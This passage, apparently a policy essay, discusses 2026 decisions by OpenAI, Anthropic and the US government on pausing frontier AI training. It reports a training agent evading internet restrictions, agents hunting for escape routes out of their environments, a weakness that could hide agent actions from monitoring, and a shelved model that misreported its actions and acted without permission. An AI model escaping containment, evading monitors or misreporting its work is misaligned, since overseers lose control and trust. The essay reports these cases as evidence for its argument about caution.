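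In late September OpenAI paused training again, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own training environments, and they found unknown flaws in almost every remaining service that offered a route to the internet. If OpenAI had waited for proof of danger before acting, those flaws would have remained. Training resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

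OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, also in September, had the least to do with ignorance of any of these decisions, though it looks the most cautious. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had measured a problem and chose not to sell the model, which Altman described as part of the normal course of business. Any of the three rules would probably have led to the same choice, though a model that passed every test would have been a harder case.

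In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company might reason this way because the table's −5 for delay applies only if nobody else deploys a similar model. If a rival does, the cautious company is worse off for waiting and society still faces the −1,000. But every company can make this argument about its rivals, and if they all act on it, none of them will wait.

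Nine months later, in an essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily put off the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay was not a response to any incident, and that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to work that includes alignment. The delay is better evidence of caution than an untested pledge, but unlike a pledge, it doesn't tell outsiders what the company will do next time.

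The American government has declined to slow AI development. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* lists his administration and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among the opponents of the slowdown that Altman and Amodei want. A defender of this policy could say that −5 is far too small a penalty for delay if it lets China take the lead. That is worth debating, but it requires estimates of how much harm a delay would do and how likely proceeding is to cause harm, because uncertainty about what AI will do doesn't make going ahead the neutral choice.

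A company would lose less by being cautious if all companies followed the same rules, and OpenAI now wants such rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Taken literally, this is close to maximin, since they would forgo every benefit of superintelligence to avoid the worst outcome.

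They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity and, like Pachocki, base the first one on whether developers can reliably monitor their models. But Pachocki concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.
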